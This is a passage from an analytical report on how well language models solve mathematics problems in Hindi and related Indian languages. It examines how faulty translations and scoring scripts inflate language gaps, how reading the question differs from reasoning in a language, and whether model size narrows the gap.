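| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Bengali | 95.6 | 95.6 | 95.2 | 99.2 | 99.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B, Bengali | 45.2 | 86.4 | 44.0 | 91.2 | 100.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B, Bengali | 74.0 | 80.8 | 70.4 | 85.6 | 97.2 |
| GPT-5 Nano, Telugu | 78.8 | 81.2 | 88.0 | 90.0 | 97.6 |

The new scoring alone raised Gemma 3 27B's score in Bengali mathematics by 41 points. The original score was so low that anyone who saw only that would conclude the model could hardly do mathematics in Bengali.

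Correcting either the problems or the scoring script alone adds 1.2 points to Gemini 2.5 Pro's score in Bengali, but correcting both adds 8.4. The old script misread about three of Gemini's 250 answers to the original problems and about 18 of its answers to the corrected ones. The new wording seems to have prompted more answers that the old script could not read, perhaps because the new translations contained more Bengali digits. Gemma 3 12B's score fell when the team corrected the problems but kept the old scoring. A team that made only one of the repairs could easily have concluded that measurement errors had little effect on Bengali scores.

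### How much of the gap was real

After both repairs, the gap between English and Bengali is two of the 250 problems (0.8 points) for Gemini 2.5 Pro and one (0.4 points) each for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The repair method helps produce this result. The team changed a problem when strong models failed it and accepted the new version once those models could solve it. A Bengali problem that was correct but hard to understand could therefore have ended up with easier wording. Gemini also wrote and checked the new translations, and may have favoured its own phrasing. The errors printed in the paper are real, so much of the original gap was clearly false. But this test cannot show that the strongest models had no gap, particularly as their scores are so close to 100% and the problems have been public for years.

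The smaller models provide better evidence, because the team did not adjust the test until those models could solve it. Gemma 3 12B still solved 97.2% of the problems in English and only 85.6% in Bengali, missing 7 in English and 36 in Bengali. Even if it solved all 7 of those English misses in Bengali, there would be 36 problems it solved only in English and 7 it solved only in Bengali, a split far too uneven to be due to chance. GPT-5 Nano, OpenAI's smallest version of GPT-5, still had a gap of 7.6 points in Telugu.

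Vals AI's *MGSM* (2026), a ranking of 75 model versions that the testing company stopped updating in January 2026, almost certainly used the uncorrected problems. Its average for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is 94.3%, while Peter and colleagues' figures for that model average 93.8% before the repairs and 99.2% after them. The ranking reports a best score of 90.4% in Bengali and attributes the differences between languages to an imbalance in the training data. Training data may well matter, but the Bengali scores are weak evidence that it does.

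### What the Bengali and Telugu results say about Hindi

These corrected scores don't necessarily apply to Hindi. Each translation has its own errors, and the people who checked GSM8K-Hi may have removed many of the kinds of error that remained in MGSM. It is also unclear whether Hindi digits would cause as many scoring errors as Bengali ones. Telugu has its own digits too, but the models seldom used them, and the new scoring barely changed the Telugu scores.

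The results cast doubt on the wide gaps on GSM8K-Hi. With the new scoring but the original, partly faulty translations, Gemma 3 27B solved 86.4% of the problems in Bengali and 85.6% in Telugu. On GSM8K-Hi it solved only 78.1%, although Hindi has more text online than either language and people had corrected the translation. GPT-OSS-20B shows the same pattern, with 90.8% in Bengali, 88.4% in Telugu and at most 83.4% in Hindi. It would be surprising if both models were really worst in Hindi, so part of the shortfall probably comes from the instructions, a limit on response length or the scoring. Running GSM8K and GSM8K-Hi with the same settings, and reading the responses marked wrong, would largely settle this.

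Stricter scoring rules can also make a failure to follow formatting instructions look like a failure in mathematics. In the test by Enevoldsen and colleagues, the share of responses that put the final number inside the required marker ranged from 94.5% in German to 77.1% in Marathi, which uses the same script as Hindi. Up to 23% of the Marathi responses may therefore have been marked wrong regardless of their mathematics. Some of them surely had wrong answers anyway, and the share that contained a correct number would show how much the rule lowered the score.

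They checked the problems much as the Google team did, but people made the decisions. They had Claude Opus 4.8 solve 20 versions of each problem, with different names and numbers, and read its reasoning wherever it answered incorrectly. If the translation was at fault, a native speaker corrected it. Claude was not among the models in the final test, so they did not tailor the problems to a model they would score.

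Writing problems in an Indian language from the start does not prevent such errors. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* examines IndicIFEval, a test of whether models follow instructions such as using a certain letter a set number of times. The questions that people wrote in Indian languages had more faults than the translated ones. One of the test's checkers silently replaced letters from Indian scripts with random Latin letters and counted those, but still produced a normal-looking score.

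The team that repaired MGSM also removed or corrected faulty entries in MILU, the collection of Indian examination questions, but the results changed much less. Three models gained 1.4 to 1.6 points, and the gains were larger in the languages with more faults.

### Questions with pictures

In *Do Multilingual VLMs Reason Equally?*, Swastik R (2026) tested eight vision-language models on 980 questions in English and six Indian languages. The pictures stayed the same, and IndicTrans2, an open translation system for Indian languages, translated the text. The first version appeared in March 2026, and a revision later that year added a long check of the translations and scoring that changes how to read the original results.

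The Hindi results appear below with figures from the revision. "Unreadable" means the software found no letter or number to mark, so it counted the answer as wrong.

| Model | English | Hindi | Gap, points | Unreadable, English | Unreadable, Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 64.9% | 44.1% | 20.8 | 3.4% | 10.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 55.4% | 43.4% | 12.0 | 2.8% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 44.6% | 9.9 | 5.7% | 6.6% |
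| Gemma 3 27B | 51.8% | 42.0% | 9.8 | 6.3% | 6.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51.3% | 34.2% | 17.1 | 6.6% | 10.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 50.3% | 34.1% | 16.2 | 21.3% | 25.0% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 45.6% | 29.8% | 15.8 | 16.2% | 17.8% |
| Aya-Vision-8B | 42.0% | 33.6% | 8.4 | 9.1% | 15.5% |

Much of the set is not school mathematics. It includes 83 mathematical word problems, 53 geometry problems and 30 college mathematics questions, which together make up about a sixth of the total. Another 400 questions come from ScienceQA, a collection of school science questions, and many of the rest ask about charts, photographs or engineering.

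Unreadable answers explain part of some gaps, but they don't fully explain any large gap. When they are excluded in both languages, Qwen3-VL-30B's gap shrinks from 20.8 points to about 18, while GPT-4o's stays at about 10. Faulty translation is a more serious problem.

### The faults in the Hindi questions

The first version checked the translation by having Gemini 2.0 Flash translate 50 questions per language and comparing the results with those of IndicTrans2. Hindi scored 0.84 for agreement, well above the chosen threshold of 0.65. The revision explains that this is weak evidence because the score only compares which characters occur in the two translations, ignoring their order and frequency. One Telugu translation that left out the question and ended in 139 dollar signs still scored 0.78.

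For the revision, a large language model compared these 300 sample translations with the English. It found a major change of meaning or a missing passage in 57 of them, or 19%. Among the 50 Hindi translations, it found such errors in 6, or 12%, but with such a small sample the true share could be from about 6% to 24%. No native speaker has confirmed these judgements, but some of the errors are obvious. "What is the mean of the numbers?" became a question about the meaning of the numbers. In a question about how many people lifted at least 46 pounds, the translation replaced the number with "P. H. 2".

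That second error came from a step meant to protect numbers and symbols. Before translation, the software replaced them with placeholders, and it failed to turn some of the placeholders back into numbers. A similar rule for units of measurement treated the last letter of "Yes" as a unit, so the Hindi option became "ye s" or "aap s", which means "you s". This affected all 77 yes-or-no questions. Point names in geometry problems also changed from Latin to Hindi letters, while the diagrams kept the Latin ones.

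If 12% of the Hindi questions were unanswerable, and GPT-4o would otherwise have solved 54.5% of them, as it did in English, faulty questions would account for roughly 6.5 points of its 9.9-point gap. The same calculation for Qwen3-VL-30B gives 7.8 points of its 20.8-point gap. The actual loss may be smaller, since a model can guess a multiple-choice answer or work out what a garbled question meant. It may also be larger, since the calculation leaves out the damaged answer options. The measured gaps are best read as upper bounds on the effect of Hindi itself. Qwen3-VL-30B very probably had a real gap, while GPT-4o's may have been only a few points.

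Translation errors also affect the comparison between subjects. Averaged over the six Indian languages, GPT-4o lost 17.2 points on MathVista, the source of the word problems and geometry, and 7.0 on ScienceQA. Swastik R first attributed the larger drop to mathematical word problems requiring more precise reading. That is plausible, but in the sample 22.6% of the MathVista translations had a major error or omission, compared with 4.9% of those from ScienceQA.

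*HinTel-AlignBench* (2025) also tested vision-language models on matching English and Hindi questions. It reports an average gap of 8.3 points, smaller than the 13.8-point average of the eight gaps in Swastik R's study. The two studies used different models and questions, and most of the tasks in *HinTel-AlignBench* are not mathematical. The models did better in Hindi on one of its five tasks.

### Step-by-step reasoning and model size

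In the first version, Swastik R claimed that asking a model to think step by step made it less accurate in Indian languages. With this instruction added in the language of the question, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy fell by 1.8 points in English and by 9.2 points in Hindi, from 34.2% to 25.0%. Swastik R's explanation was that the model could not reason coherently in languages it was not fluent in.

The revision's figures for unreadable answers suggest a simpler explanation for much of the loss:

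| Language | Change in accuracy, points | Change in unreadable answers, points |
|---|---|---|
| Bengali | −14.4 | +13.4 |
| Kannada | −11.4 | +17.1 |
| Hindi | −9.2 | +13.0 |
| Telugu | −4.1 | +1.7 |
| Tamil | +1.0 | −5.8 |
| Marathi | +3.3 | −3.7 |

In all six languages, accuracy moved in the opposite direction to the number of unreadable answers. Among the Hindi answers the software could read, accuracy dropped from about 38% to 33%, so the instruction may still have done some harm. But the model may have reached a correct answer in many of the responses the software could not read. Hindi takes more tokens than English, so some longer solutions could have hit the length limit before they reached an answer.

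Another problem with multiple-choice questions was that the software took the first separate letter from A to D in the response as the answer. That works when a model replies with a single letter, but in a worked solution the first such letter could be a point in a diagram or an option the model went on to reject. The experiment therefore gives a school little reason to discourage pupils from asking for worked solutions in Hindi.

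The comparison of model sizes has a similar flaw. Across the six Indian languages, Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 4.3 points higher on average than the 7-billion-parameter version, but the two were level in Hindi, and the larger model was 1 point worse in English. It scored 63.9% on the English multiple-choice questions but only 2.8% on questions that required a number, because it wrote long solutions without a clear final answer. Because the format of its answers lowered its score so much, the comparison cannot show how the extra parameters affected its reasoning in either language.

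### The strongest models of late 2026

Developers of the newest models publish Hindi scores mainly for general knowledge. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* uses Global-MMLU, a translated version of MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to biology. Each result is a model's accuracy in another language as a percentage of its accuracy in English. The Hindi results are 99.4% for Claude Fable 5.2, 99.2% for Claude Opus 5.5, 98.5% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 96.6% for the small Claude Haiku 5.5.

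Anthropic does not give the English accuracies there, so readers cannot calculate the gaps in points. If a model solved 90% of questions in English, keeping 99.4% of that accuracy would mean a gap of about half a point. Keeping 96.6% would mean a gap of about 3 points, or 13 errors in a hundred questions instead of 10.

The scores also leave out questions that safety filters blocked or that the model did not answer, which make up as much as 1.7% of the questions for a given score. That is more than the 0.6% by which Fable 5.2 falls short of its English result, so the omitted questions could affect that comparison. Anthropic ran all the models at their highest effort setting, which may be higher than a pupil gets with a free chatbot.

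In *Hindi Language*, a ranking by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scores 94 out of 100, Claude Opus 4.6 scores 92 and GPT-5 scores 91. The ranking draws on a shorter version of Global-MMLU and does not include the leading models of late 2026. OpenAI uses MMMLU, another translated version of MMLU, but OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* describes it as saturated, meaning the best models all score too high for the test to separate them.

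MMLU includes some mathematics, but these overall figures do not show how well a model did on it. A search in early December 2026 found no separate Hindi mathematics score for Claude Fable 5.2 or the other leading closed models. The closest evidence is from 2025, when GPT-5 had a gap of 3.6 points between English and Hindi on JEE Advanced, and GPT-OSS-120B came within about 3 points of its English score on grade-school problems. The newest models probably do at least as well, given how much they have improved in mathematics generally and how little they lose in Hindi on general knowledge.

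These tests also use Hindi in its own script, but many people type it in Latin letters on their phones. Anthropic advises developers to use the native script for the best results. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* reports an experiment with Malayalam, a language of southern India. One model, trained on Malayalam in its own script, solved 78.5% of the GSM8K problems in that script but only 30.1% when they were in Latin letters.

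## Experiments that separate reading Hindi from reasoning in Hindi

A model that gets a Hindi question wrong may have misread it, or read it correctly and then made a mistake while writing its steps in Hindi. Ordinary tests cannot distinguish these errors because they let the model choose its reasoning language. That may be partly why asking for step-by-step reasoning has had mixed effects. It closed a 15-point gap for Gemini 2.0 Flash on JEE physics questions. On JEE questions with pictures, *HinTel-AlignBench* reports that it raised a Gemma model's accuracy by 13.8 points in English but only 2.2 in Hindi. It lowered accuracy in Bengali and Kannada for one model that Swastik R tested, and the software also failed to read more of the answers in those languages.

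### Four combinations of languages

Researchers can separate reading from reasoning by choosing the two languages independently. They put the question in English or Hindi and write the opening words of the chain of thought themselves, such as "I will start thinking in Hindi. First," so that the model continues in that language. These invented scores show how the four combinations divide a gap:

| | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Hindi |
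|---|---|---|
| Question in English | 90% | 80% |
| Question in Hindi | 84% | 70% |

The gap is 90 − 70 = 20 points. Switching only the question to Hindi lowers the score by 6 points, and switching only the reasoning lowers it by 10. The remaining 4 points appear only when both are in Hindi, perhaps because a model that interprets a Hindi sentence less reliably has more trouble building on it in Hindi. Splitting those 4 points equally attributes 8 points of the gap to reading and 12 to reasoning.

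If this model normally reasons in English, the gap for a pupil who asks in Hindi will be only 6 points. The 12 points lost to reasoning in Hindi matter only if someone makes the model work that way.

### Results for Bengali

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Input Understanding*, ran all four combinations on Qwen3, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. They tested English and 11 other languages, but not Hindi. The closest to Hindi was Bengali, a related language with its own script. The problems came from PolyMath, a multilingual test with 125 problems per language at each difficulty level.

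These are the scores of the 8-billion-parameter model, in per cent. The last two columns divide each gap as in the invented example.

| Level | English question, English reasoning | Bengali question, English reasoning | English question, Bengali reasoning | Bengali question, Bengali reasoning | Reading part, points | Reasoning part, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 94.4 | 84.0 | 87.2 | 80.8 | 8.4 | 5.2 |
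| Medium | 53.6 | 41.6 | 34.4 | 26.4 | 10.0 | 17.2 |
| High | 40.8 | 35.2 | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.2 | 25.6 |

Reading Bengali lowered the model's accuracy more than reasoning in Bengali did on the easiest problems, but reasoning accounted for nearly all of the loss on the hardest ones. The contrast was even sharper in Telugu, where the model solved 34.4% of the hardest problems when it reasoned in English and 4.0% when it reasoned in Telugu.

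The results for the medium level are less reliable than those for the other two. With English reasoning, the model solved 48.8% of the medium problems in Telugu but only 34.4% in French, and it did better on the hardest French problems (39.2%) than on the medium ones. French is surely no harder for the model to read than Telugu, so something other than language must have lowered some of these scores.

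A limit on response length probably also inflated the reasoning part of the gap. Zhang and colleagues allowed 8,192 tokens per response at the medium level and 16,384 at the high level. Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?*, allowed 32,768. With that longer limit, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved 74.7% of the medium problems in English, compared with 53.6% in the test by Zhang and colleagues. The shorter limit seems to have cut off many solutions even in English, and the same solution usually takes more tokens in Bengali. The experiment by Zhang and colleagues therefore shows that reasoning in Bengali lowered accuracy under a fixed limit, but not how much of that loss would remain with a longer one.

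### Turning a solution into a graph

To find out where the solutions went wrong, Zhang and colleagues represented each problem as a directed acyclic graph. Each node is a fact or result that can be checked, and each arrow leads from one node to another that depends on it. The arrows never form a loop, since no result can depend on itself.

For the field that is 200 metres wide and twice as long, the graph could have four nodes: width = 200, length = 400, length + width = 600 and perimeter = 1,200. One arrow leads from the width to the length, two from the width and the length to their sum, and one from the sum to the perimeter. A model that does not double the sum and answers 600 establishes three of the four nodes and three of the four arrows. A model that takes the length to be 100 also answers 600 but establishes only the width and none of the arrows.

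The team had Qwen3.6-Plus write five English solutions to each problem, to allow for different valid methods. Another model, GPT-5.4, turned these into graphs and compared each tested solution with all five, counting only the best match. GPT-5.4 also looked for harmful steps, such as wrong arithmetic, contradictions and pointless repetition. Two people checked 240 cases and found 97.5% of the nodes and 96.5% of the arrows valid. They confirmed 146 of the 162 steps that GPT-5.4 had flagged as harmful.

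In the graph analysis, every question was in English, so misread Bengali or Telugu cannot explain the results. These are the figures for the 8-billion-parameter model:

| Level and reasoning language | Nodes established | Arrows preserved | Harmful steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, English | 96% | 91% | 1% |
| Low, Bengali | 94% | 90% | 4% |
| Low, Telugu | 86% | 77% | 7% |
| High, English | 59% | 45% | 7% |
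| High, Bengali | 29% | 15% | 31% |
| High, Telugu | 18% | 6% | 43% |

The Bengali solutions were almost as complete as the English ones on easy problems. On hard problems, they contained half as many of the necessary results as the English ones, and nearly a third of their steps were harmful.

A Swahili example shows how leaving out one result can make later steps wrong. The model had to take a quarter of 1,000 and then a third of what remained. It worked out that a quarter was 250, but never wrote that 750 remained, and took a third of 250. In another example, the model calculated tax on the price before a discount, and then repeated itself until it reached its output limit.

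Zhang and colleagues tried stopping the model when it began to repeat itself and having it start again. On the medium problems, this raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score from 4.8% to 35.2% in Swahili, but only from 8.0% to 8.8% in Telugu, a gain of one problem out of 125. Repetition was evidently not the main obstacle in Telugu, and there is little reason to expect the fix to help much in Hindi.

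### When the model misreads the question

Kang and colleagues considered a more common situation, in which a model receives a question in another language but reasons mostly in English. They placed a correct English translation of the question at the start of the model's reasoning and measured how much its accuracy rose. They did not test Hindi either. These are the Bengali results for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model:

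| Level | English question | Bengali question | Bengali question with English translation | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 96.5% | 83.2% | 94.4% | 84% |
| Medium | 74.7% | 64.8% | 68.5% | 37% |
| High | 53.9% | 44.8% | 49.1% | 47% |

Kang and colleagues conclude that the gap between languages comes mainly from failures of understanding. That fits the easy Bengali problems, but on the harder ones a perfect translation closed less than half of the gap. Languages with wider gaps count for more in their overall figure, especially Swahili, where the translation raised accuracy on easy problems from 29.3% to 88.0%. Hindi is probably closer to Bengali than to Swahili in this respect, because models are trained on much more Hindi than Swahili.

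Zhang and colleagues say instead that understanding is only part of the problem. Both teams could be right about the same model, because they measured different things. Kang and colleagues let the model reason in English, so their experiment doesn't measure the effect of writing the steps in Bengali.

Models also misread problems that nobody has translated. For *Large Language Models for Math Education in Low-Resource Languages* (Kishanthan, Thushalika and colleagues, 2026), native speakers wrote 150 problems each in Sinhala and Tamil, with matching versions in English. Sinhala, unlike Tamil, belongs to the same language family as Hindi. Simple arithmetic carried over well from English, but all four models tested lost accuracy on problems with mixed units. In one, Claude read "2 ms" correctly as two milliseconds in English but as two seconds in Sinhala and Tamil, and gave a speed of 4 metres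 per second instead of 0.004. Each type of problem had only 25 examples per language, so the study is better at revealing kinds of error than at measuring how common they are.

### New numbers in old problems

A model's training data may have included a well-known problem and its answer. To reduce this advantage, *MGSM-Pro* turns 248 of the MGSM problems into templates and fills each with five new sets of numbers. It covers nine languages, none of them Indian. The script of Amharic, an Ethiopian language, joins vowels to consonants as Hindi's does, but models are trained on far less Amharic text than Hindi.

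Two models solved the new versions both in English and in the language of the question. These are their scores in per cent:

| Model and question language | Original numbers, English reasoning | New numbers, English reasoning | New numbers, reasoning in the question's language |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3, English | 98.4 | 92.7 | 91.8 |
| DeepSeek V3, Swahili | 90.7 | 86.3 | 82.7 |
| DeepSeek V3, Amharic | 76.2 | 71.9 | 69.9 |
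| Gemini 2.5 Flash, English | 96.8 | 83.1 | 83.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Swahili | 91.5 | 80.3 | 78.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Amharic | 81.9 | 71.0 | 68.1 |

The two English rows give an idea of how much the scores vary by chance or with the wording of the instructions. The model reasons in English in both of the last two columns, yet its scores differ by almost a point.

The language of the question mattered much more than the language of the reasoning. With the new numbers, DeepSeek V3 lost about 21 points when the question was in Amharic instead of English, but only 2 more when it also reasoned in Amharic. This agrees with the results on the easy Bengali problems, where reading accounted for more of the loss than reasoning. MGSM problems also have short solutions, so a model has less chance to lose track of its steps.

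The new numbers lowered scores in every language, but they did not always widen the gap with English. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 13.7 points in English and 10.9 in Amharic. DeepSeek V3, however, lost 9 to 10 points in each of three West African languages, compared with 5.7 in English.

GPT-5.4 then sorted the errors into misunderstandings of language, faulty logic and wrong arithmetic. An answer could contain more than one kind. DeepSeek V3 made language errors on 1.2% of the problems in English, 19.2% in Amharic and 62.0% in Twi, a language of Ghana. Its arithmetic errors stayed between 2.4% and 6.0% in all nine languages. Gemini 2.5 Flash made more arithmetic errors than DeepSeek V3, but no more in other languages than in English. This supports the idea that a calculation such as 400 + 200 is no harder in a Hindi solution, although nobody tested it in Hindi.

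Logical errors increased almost as steeply as language errors. *MGSM-Pro* attributes this to misunderstandings that later lead to faulty reasoning. That is plausible, but a judge that has found a misreading may also be more likely to mark the logic that follows from it as wrong.

Stronger models lose much less accuracy when the problems aren't in English. When the problems were given new numbers and the model reasoned in English, Gemini 3.0 Pro solved 94.4% of them in English and 93.0% in Swahili. Since Hindi has far more text online than Swahili, a model this good would probably have little trouble reading grade-school problems in Hindi.

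### What happened when researchers tested Hindi

For *The Reasoning Lingua Franca*, Saji, Dabre and colleagues (2025) translated MGSM into Hindi with Sarvam AI's translation model and checked the result by hand. They had six open-weight models reason either in English or in the language of the question, and ran each test four times. The study therefore compares English and Hindi reasoning on Hindi questions, but it doesn't test Hindi reasoning on English questions.

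Reasoning in English was generally more accurate than reasoning in the language of the question, especially for languages with less training text. The advantage was again larger on the harder task, GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 expert-level science questions that the team also translated into Hindi.

When the models reasoned in English, they also checked their work and tried new approaches more often. This may have helped, but it could equally be a sign that they were already doing well. *What Makes Good Multilingual Reasoning?* (2026) links re-evaluating earlier steps to higher accuracy in English, but repeated corrections to lower accuracy in Bengali.

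Reasoning in English also appears to introduce translation errors. Saji and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to look for mistranslations in the wrong answers that QwQ-32B, another Qwen model, reached when reasoning in English. On MGSM, GPT-4o mini classified 77% of the wrong answers to questions in low-resource languages, which in the paper include Hindi, as caused by mistranslation, compared with 30% for high-resource languages. Native speakers agreed with its classifications in 78% of 50 Hindi cases, so the exact shares are uncertain.

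The paper argues that reasoning in the original language would have avoided these errors. But GPT-4o mini was given only the question and the English reasoning, so its verdicts cannot show whether the tested model would have solved the same problem in Hindi. A model that mistranslates a sentence may also misunderstand it when reasoning in Hindi.

In the paper's Hindi example, Mike has three pen pals who each send him two five-page letters a week, and he answers each letter with one of the same length. He takes six minutes to write a page, so he spends 3 × 2 × 5 × 6 = 180 minutes, or three hours, writing each week. QwQ-32B got this right in Hindi but answered two hours in English, after writing that Mike sends two letters a week.

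The error comes partly from the Hindi wording. Its literal translation is that they send two letters "in each week". Because "each" applies to the week, the sentence does not make clear that each pen pal sends two letters. The model did change "they" to "he", but the translation it was given had already lost part of the original meaning, even though it had been checked by hand.

### Which language a tutor should reason in

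A developer building a Hindi tutor has three main options. The model can start from an English translation of the question, read the Hindi directly but reason in English, or do everything in Hindi. The closest figures covering all three are for Bengali and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The first row is from *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning* (Kang and Kim, 2026) and the other accuracy figures are from Zhang and colleagues, so small differences between the two sources mean little.

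| Method | Accuracy in Bengali | Cost | What the pupil can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate first, reason in English | 91.2% on easy problems, up from 82.9% without translation | About twice as much per question | The final explanation, if it is in the pupil's language |
| Read the original, reason in English | 79.2% on easy problems, 36.0% on the hardest | No translation fee, and English steps take fewer tokens | The final explanation, if it is in the pupil's language |
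| Read and reason in the pupil's language | 76.0% on easy problems, 10.4% on the hardest | No translation fee, but every step takes more tokens | Every step |

Translating first gained a small model 8 points. It doubled the cost because Kang and Kim translated with GPT-4.1, a more expensive model than the one that solved the problem, but a question still cost only about 0.4 US cents, and the average wait barely changed.

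They also trained the model to request a translation only when it needed one. Its average accuracy across ten languages and four tests came close to that of translating everything, at less than half the cost. But on the easy problems in Bengali, accuracy was 81.6%, slightly lower than with no translation. The training had used Arabic, Thai and Swahili, and the model requested translations mostly in languages it handled very poorly. A Hindi tutor might have the same problem, since a model can be good enough at Hindi to attempt every question and still misread some.

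Zhang and colleagues argue for developing reasoning in Hindi even if, as these figures suggest, a model solves more problems in English. In education, they say, the steps are part of what the user needs, and nobody can assume the user knows English. If a model works in English and tells a Hindi-medium pupil only that the perimeter is 1,200 metres, the pupil has not learned how to find it.

That is a good reason to explain the solution in Hindi, but the model does not have to find it in Hindi. A chain of thought is often full of doubts and false starts, and a pupil is better off with a short, orderly explanation written afterwards. Kang and colleagues found that almost no accuracy was lost between the reasoning and the final response. In Bengali, the answers in both were right about equally often.

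Getting the explanation in the right language can be harder. When Zhang and colleagues asked the 4-billion-parameter model to reason in English and respond in Telugu, it solved 46.4% of the medium problems, compared with 8.0% when it reasoned in Telugu. But only 21.6% of its responses met their standard for being in Telugu. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Bengali Math Word Problem Solving* (2025) reports that QwQ answered Bengali questions only in English, whatever the instructions. A developer can have another model translate the explanation into Hindi, but this adds cost and may introduce errors.

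The explanation must also be correct. In *MathShikkha* (2026), a study of small models in Bengali, people judged both the reasoning and the answer. Half of the answers were right, but almost a third of those came with incorrect reasoning. In *Beg to Differ* (2025), Ovalle, Ross and colleagues tested Hindi, but on history, politics and general facts instead of mathematics. Depending on the model, the reasoning failed to support the model's own answer in 3% to 8% of the Hindi responses and 1% to 3% of the English ones. The researchers translated the Hindi responses into English before another model judged them, which may explain some of the difference.

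None of these studies graded Hindi explanations of mathematics that a model wrote after reasoning in English. That would be the most useful test for a developer choosing between the methods, and Hindi-speaking teachers would have to read the explanations.

A pupil can help catch a misreading if the tutor shows how it interpreted the question. Kang and Kim found that models' reasoning often includes doubt about a question's meaning, even though the final answer is confident. If a tutor first restated the field problem in simple Hindi, saying that the length is twice the width, the pupil would have a chance to correct any misreading before the tutor began to calculate.

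## Model size as an explanation

Larger models usually solve more problems in any language. Closed models such as GPT-4 beat the open ones on both English and Hindi problems, and Anand and colleagues say this "can be attributed to the vast difference in the number of parameters". Their claim is narrower than saying that small models struggle with Hindi because they are small.

The study did not test model size as an explanation. OpenAI and Google have not published the sizes of their closed models, and the open models all had 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the results cannot show the effect of changing size. But models of the same size can score very differently. On the English GSM8K problems, LLeMMA-7B scored 14% and WizardMath-7B scored 71%, only 4 points below Gemini 1.0 Pro.

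Even if larger models are better at math, that does not explain the language gap. A larger model that scores 20 points higher than a smaller one in both English and Hindi has the same gap. Size narrows the gap only if it helps more in Hindi than in English, which can be tested by comparing models that differ in little besides size.

### Larger and smaller models of one family

Meta's Llama 3.1 family allows such a comparison. Kamath and colleagues measured the Hindi scores below on GSM8K-Hi, and Meta reported the English scores for GSM8K.

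| | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-405B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in English | 84.5% | 96.8% |
| Accuracy in Hindi | 61.3% | 86.3% |
| Language gap | 23.2 points | 10.5 points |
| Share of English accuracy kept in Hindi | 73% | 89% |
| Errors in Hindi relative to English | 2.5 times as many | 4.3 times as many |

The model with 50 times as many parameters has less than half the gap. The two teams may have used different prompts, so the gaps are approximate, but even a perfect English score would give the larger model a gap of less than 14 points. The ratio of Hindi errors to English errors is still higher for the larger model, because it makes hardly any mistakes in English. A Hindi-medium pupil would still be much better off using the larger model, which gets 14 answers in a hundred wrong instead of 39.

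Most of the benefit of increasing model size may come well before 405 billion parameters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports scores on MGSM, which has no Hindi, of 68.9% for the 8-billion-parameter model, 86.9% for the 70-billion model and 91.6% for the 405-billion model.

OpenAI's GPT-OSS models also fit the size explanation. The 20-billion-parameter version had a much wider gap than the 120-billion-parameter one, although scoring problems may account for some of the difference. Swastik R's comparison of two Qwen2.5-VL models does not help test the explanation, because the larger model gave so many answers that the software could not read.

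A wider test comes from Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026), in *INCLUDE-2.0*, who collected examination questions in 91 languages and had GPT-5.5 translate them into English. To study size, they used only questions whose answers are the same everywhere, such as those on mathematics, physics and logic. These are the average gaps between English and the original languages, worked out from their scores:

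| Family | Smaller model | Gap, points | Larger model | Gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8B | 16.3 | 70B | 10.1 |
| Aya Expanse | 8B | 16.5 | 32B | 13.0 |
| Qwen3 | 8B | 9.6 | 32B | 7.3 |
| Gemma 3 | 4B | 9.2 | 27B | 4.0 |
| Apertus | 8B | 9.2 | 70B | 9.2 |

The gap narrows in four of the five families and stays the same in Apertus, a Swiss model. But Romanou and colleagues fitted one statistical model to all the open-weight models together and concluded that there is no reliable evidence of narrowing. They estimated a slight narrowing, but the result was also compatible with none.

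Differences between model families probably explain why the pattern is so weak in the combined analysis. For example, Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters has a slightly narrower gap than Llama 3.1 with 70 billion. Someone choosing a model for Hindi would learn more from its family than from its parameter count.

The questions in this test were translated from the other languages into English, so mistranslations lower the English score and make the gap look too small. That may be partly why three of the four closed models did better in the original languages. Gemini 3.5 Flash, for example, scored 81.1% in the original languages and 75.5% in English.

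*PluraMath* (Hämmerl, Dementieva and colleagues, 2026) compared models of different sizes on mathematics in Hindi and 17 other languages. Small models' scores often varied a lot between languages, while those of large recent models varied less. GPT-5.4 averaged 15.7% in these 18 languages and 16.2% in four widely used ones. But these scores are so low partly because the study allowed only about 2,000 tokens per response, and many models reached that limit before giving an answer. A model that can't finish in any language will have similar scores in all of them, even if its mathematical ability differs between them.

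### Larger models that do worse in Hindi

On GSM8K-Hi, smaller models often outscore larger ones from other families. Krutrim-2, an Indian model with 12 billion parameters, solved 56.6% of the problems, while the smaller Llama-3.1-8B solved 61.3%. The difference of 63 problems out of 1,319 is too large to attribute confidently to chance. Aya-expanse-8b, also smaller than Krutrim-2, solved 64.5%.

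At the other end of the list, Llama-3.1-405B was the largest model but came third. Qwen3-235B scored 89.7%, and GPT-OSS-120B scored at least 93.4%.

Kamath and colleagues conclude that size is "not the sole determinant of performance", citing Aya's lead over larger models. Aya beats the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 by only one problem, but its 8-point lead over Krutrim-2 is solid. Both comparisons are of accuracy in Hindi, not of the gap between English and Hindi.

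Parameter counts also mean different things in different models. Llama-3.1-405B uses all its parameters for every token. Qwen3-235B is a mixture-of-experts model, which stores many groups of parameters, called experts, and uses only a few for each token. It uses about 22 billion parameters per token, far fewer than Llama-3.1-405B, but still scored higher in Hindi.

### English and Hindi at 1, 4 and 8 billion parameters

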